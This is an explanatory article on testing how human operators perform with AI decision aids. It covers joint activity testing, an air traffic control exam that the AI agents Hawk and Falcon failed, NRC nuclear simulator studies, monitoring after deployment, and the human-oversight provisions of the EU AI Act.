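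Morey and Rayo also want to use the shape of the curve to predict performance in situations that nobody has tested. This is the most ambitious and least certain part of the method. A curve based on increasingly subtle heart-rate changes may be little help in predicting what happens when a sensor fails. The nurse experiment also had only ten patients, despite its 462 participants, so the result for one range of AI performance could depend on the peculiarities of two or three patients.

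The developers of joint activity testing admit that it takes considerable planning and expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm. According to AI Frontiers, they are writing software and a step-by-step guide so that people with little statistical training can run simpler versions early in development, while it is still affordable to change the AI.

They also say that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict an aid's effect in practice, a claim in which they have an obvious interest. They report that every AI product they tested had looked impressive in isolation, that each test revealed significant weaknesses, and that organisations used the results to decide whether to accept, reject or invest further in a product. They do not report whether accidents or harm to patients fell as a result, which would be the best evidence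 that the tests work.

### Why fixing the faults is not enough

Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that patching the software after a test reveals a failure does not alone make a system safer, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can introduce new ones.

A patch can also change how operators behave. In the example above, suppose a patch makes the aid right in 96 cases out of 100. Operators notice the improvement and check less, so they lose 50 points when the aid is wrong. The average team score falls to 79.9, below what the operators achieved without the aid, even though the aid is more accurate than before.

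Known faults still need fixing, but an update is a reason to test again with operators and to measure how well they recover from errors as well as how often errors occur. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a way to measure recovery in a simulator by tracking people and machines before, during and after a disturbance. Its committee considered such methods promising but in need of further validation.

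The Ohio State University team has begun a list of design principles to help operators recover. The first is that a machine should show how its picture of the situation differs from reality, even when it has not detected the difference. A simple way to do this is to display a risk score beside the time of the last blood test, so that a nurse can see, for example, that the result is nine hours old even if the software has not detected a problem.

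### An exam for AI air traffic controllers

UK researchers have tried a different approach, giving AI agents the exams that human trainees take. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assessed Hawk and Falcon, the two Project Bluebird agents whose displays controllers had found hard to trust. The researchers adapted NATS's five-month basic course for new controllers, which must meet the UK Civil Aviation Authority's legal requirements.

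Trainees on the course control simulated traffic in a fictional sector called Medway. The researchers rebuilt its exercises in their own simulator. Developers could practise on about 30 of them, but the exam exercises stayed hidden. For each assessment, an agent handled three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched, graded its performance and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then considered the reports together and rated each of the four areas satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, an agent had to be satisfactory in all four.

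| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent passed. Falcon always kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, the permitted minimum. But trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, because a pilot may respond late or the wind may change, and Falcon did not always do this. Hawk also kept its aircraft apart, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. An automated test that only counted breaches of the minimum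 would have given both agents a perfect safety score.

One weakness of expert grading is that instructors do not always agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings. Carvell and colleagues describe the agreement as strong, though moderate seems more accurate. Instructors graded agents at least as consistently as they graded trainees, which supports using the exam for both.

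Hawk's improvement also raises the patching problem. Its developers changed its rules in response to the first reports, for example to make it detect conflicts earlier. The paper describes only one set of three exam exercises, and if Hawk was tested on the same three in August, its better grades may not carry over to unfamiliar traffic.

"Human-in-the-loop" here means that people acted as judges. No controller shared the airspace with Hawk or had to correct it, and the assessment left out communication and human factors, the other two areas in which NATS grades trainees. A pass would therefore show that an agent could control simple traffic to a beginner's standard, but not whether a controller supervising the agent would notice its mistakes. The same exercises could test this if controllers worked alone in some and alongside Hawk in others, with instructors grading the results.

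### The US nuclear data programme

A regulator can also gather evidence about a type of automation before any company asks for approval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the safety of control-room designs, but much of its human-factors guidance came from aviation and military research. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) explains that those findings may not apply to nuclear plants. The NRC had some data on licensed operators from experiments at the Halden Reactor Project and a database of training sessions. In 2012 it started a project to buy a low-cost simulator and collect more data.

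Operating crews are expensive and hard to recruit, so the NRC and the University of Central Florida trained students to do the simpler parts of the job on panels with fewer controls than real ones. A later experiment with former operators found that their workload was broadly similar to the students', with some differences.

The programme's two recent experiments on automated procedures, with 45 and 31 students, included deliberate errors. In the second, the software gave wrong results in six of 45 steps. Watkins and colleagues found that dependence on the automation was about 94% when students checked equipment but 47% when they watched for changes. Students also responded correctly to only about 60% of the changes on a separate set of gauges, though they had little else to do. Averaging these figures would hide that students depended on the software least for watching instruments, where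 their own performance was weakest.

The NRC does not treat these reports as regulatory guidance, and they do not show that any particular product is safe. But NRC reviewers can use them to decide what to ask for. For example, some companies want one crew to run several small reactors, and the poor results on the separate gauges suggest testing crews with several simulated reactors at once.

### What a simulation cannot reproduce

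Rare failures are hard to simulate because a test at the natural rate would contain hardly any. If an aid fails once in 1,000 cases and 50 operators handle ten cases each, there is a 61% chance that no operator will see a failure. Testers therefore have to plant failures, but operators who have seen one will look out for the next. The most realistic result is each operator's response to the first failure after a long run of correct outputs. Each operator can provide only one such observation, so a good test needs many operators.

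No test lasting a few hours can reproduce months of getting used to an aid. The students in the NRC experiments trusted the software only moderately, although it was right about nine times in ten. Watkins and colleagues warn that excessive trust may become more of a problem as operators gain confidence in a system. The researchers also found that workload was very low, which did little harm in a short session but could lead to boredom and errors over a full shift.

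Participants also know that nobody will die if they are wrong. They may take less care than at work, or more because researchers are watching, so it is hard to tell which way this distorts the results. The NRC experiments simplified the setting further by using scripted colleagues, so no real colleague could catch an error or add to the confusion.

Hospitals can reduce some of these problems by trying a product on site before buying it. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* describes test deployments as a way to check whether a technology fits local systems. A trial on one ward would include real interruptions and the local mix of patients, but it would probably be too short to reveal a slow change in habits.

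### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring can follow operators for years and record failures that no tester thought to plant. The records must include what the AI displayed, what the operator did and what turned out to be true to be useful. A hospital that records only the algorithm's accuracy will not notice if nurses gradually stop questioning its output. Where time allows, the hospital could also record each nurse's opinion before she sees the algorithm's score, which would reveal any change in her unaided judgement.

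The choice of measure also matters. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* warns that a fall in prescribing can look safe in crude figures even when patients are going without treatment they need. Similarly, a ward may have fewer emergency calls because its patients are healthier or because its nurses have been wrongly reassured.

Monitoring one hospital may take too long. The general-ward aid from the earlier alarm calculation misses five dangerous cases in 10,000, so a hospital that assesses 100 cases a day would have one such miss every 20 days. If the proportion of these misses that nurses catch fell from 80% to 60%, the hospital would need about 80 misses from before the fall and 80 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Collecting each set would take more than four years. Ten such hospitals that pooled their records could collect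 each set in just over five months.

Once everyone uses the aid, a hospital also can no longer compare aided work with unaided work. The Copenhagen dispatch trial kept this comparison by randomly hiding alerts. A hospital could do the same for a limited period while it does not know whether the aid helps, but hiding alerts becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence that they help.

### What European law requires

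Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, detect when it is behaving abnormally, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

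Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them through its Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under certain EU safety laws. The listed high-risk uses include software that classifies emergency calls or sorts emergency patients by urgency.

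Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in certified aircraft equipment, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA published a proposal for this in November 2025, followed by the June 2026 concept paper described earlier. EASA's guidance covers human factors and distinguishes between systems that carry out tasks for a person and systems that work with the person towards a shared goal. The concept paper is not binding, and companies must still comply with existing aviation law.

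### Whether the rules require proof

Morey, Rayo and Woods object that Article 14 and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, call for human oversight without examining how AI changes the overseers' decisions. This is a fair description of Article 14 alone. A provider could supply a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias, but Article 14 does not say how to establish that an operator would press the button in time.

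The criticism is less convincing when applied to the whole Act. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and to ensure the systems meet the Act's other requirements, including effective oversight. On that basis, a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence from real operators. But the Act does not explicitly require tests with operators, results for cases where the AI is wrong, or a limit on how much worse people may perform in those cases. A provider who tested only the algorithm might argue that it had complied.

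*Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety* notes that the European Commission has called for harmonised standards to support the EU AI Act. If these standards required separate test results for strong, mediocre and poor AI performance, Article 14 would be much easier to enforce.

The Act's monitoring rules have a similar gap. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and, where relevant, to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. It does not specifically mention interaction with operators. Hospitals and other users must also monitor the system, but they follow the provider's instructions, which may not cover operators' behaviour.

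Lawmakers can require more, as older safety rules do. Under EASA's certification specification CS 25.1302, the manufacturer of a large aeroplane must show that trained pilots can safely do their tasks with the flight-deck equipment, both with each item and with all of it together. The NRC's reviewers examine whether a control-room design keeps workload acceptable and helps operators stay vigilant. Both rules require applicants to demonstrate how well people perform with the equipment, though neither guarantees a test in which the AI is confidently wrong.
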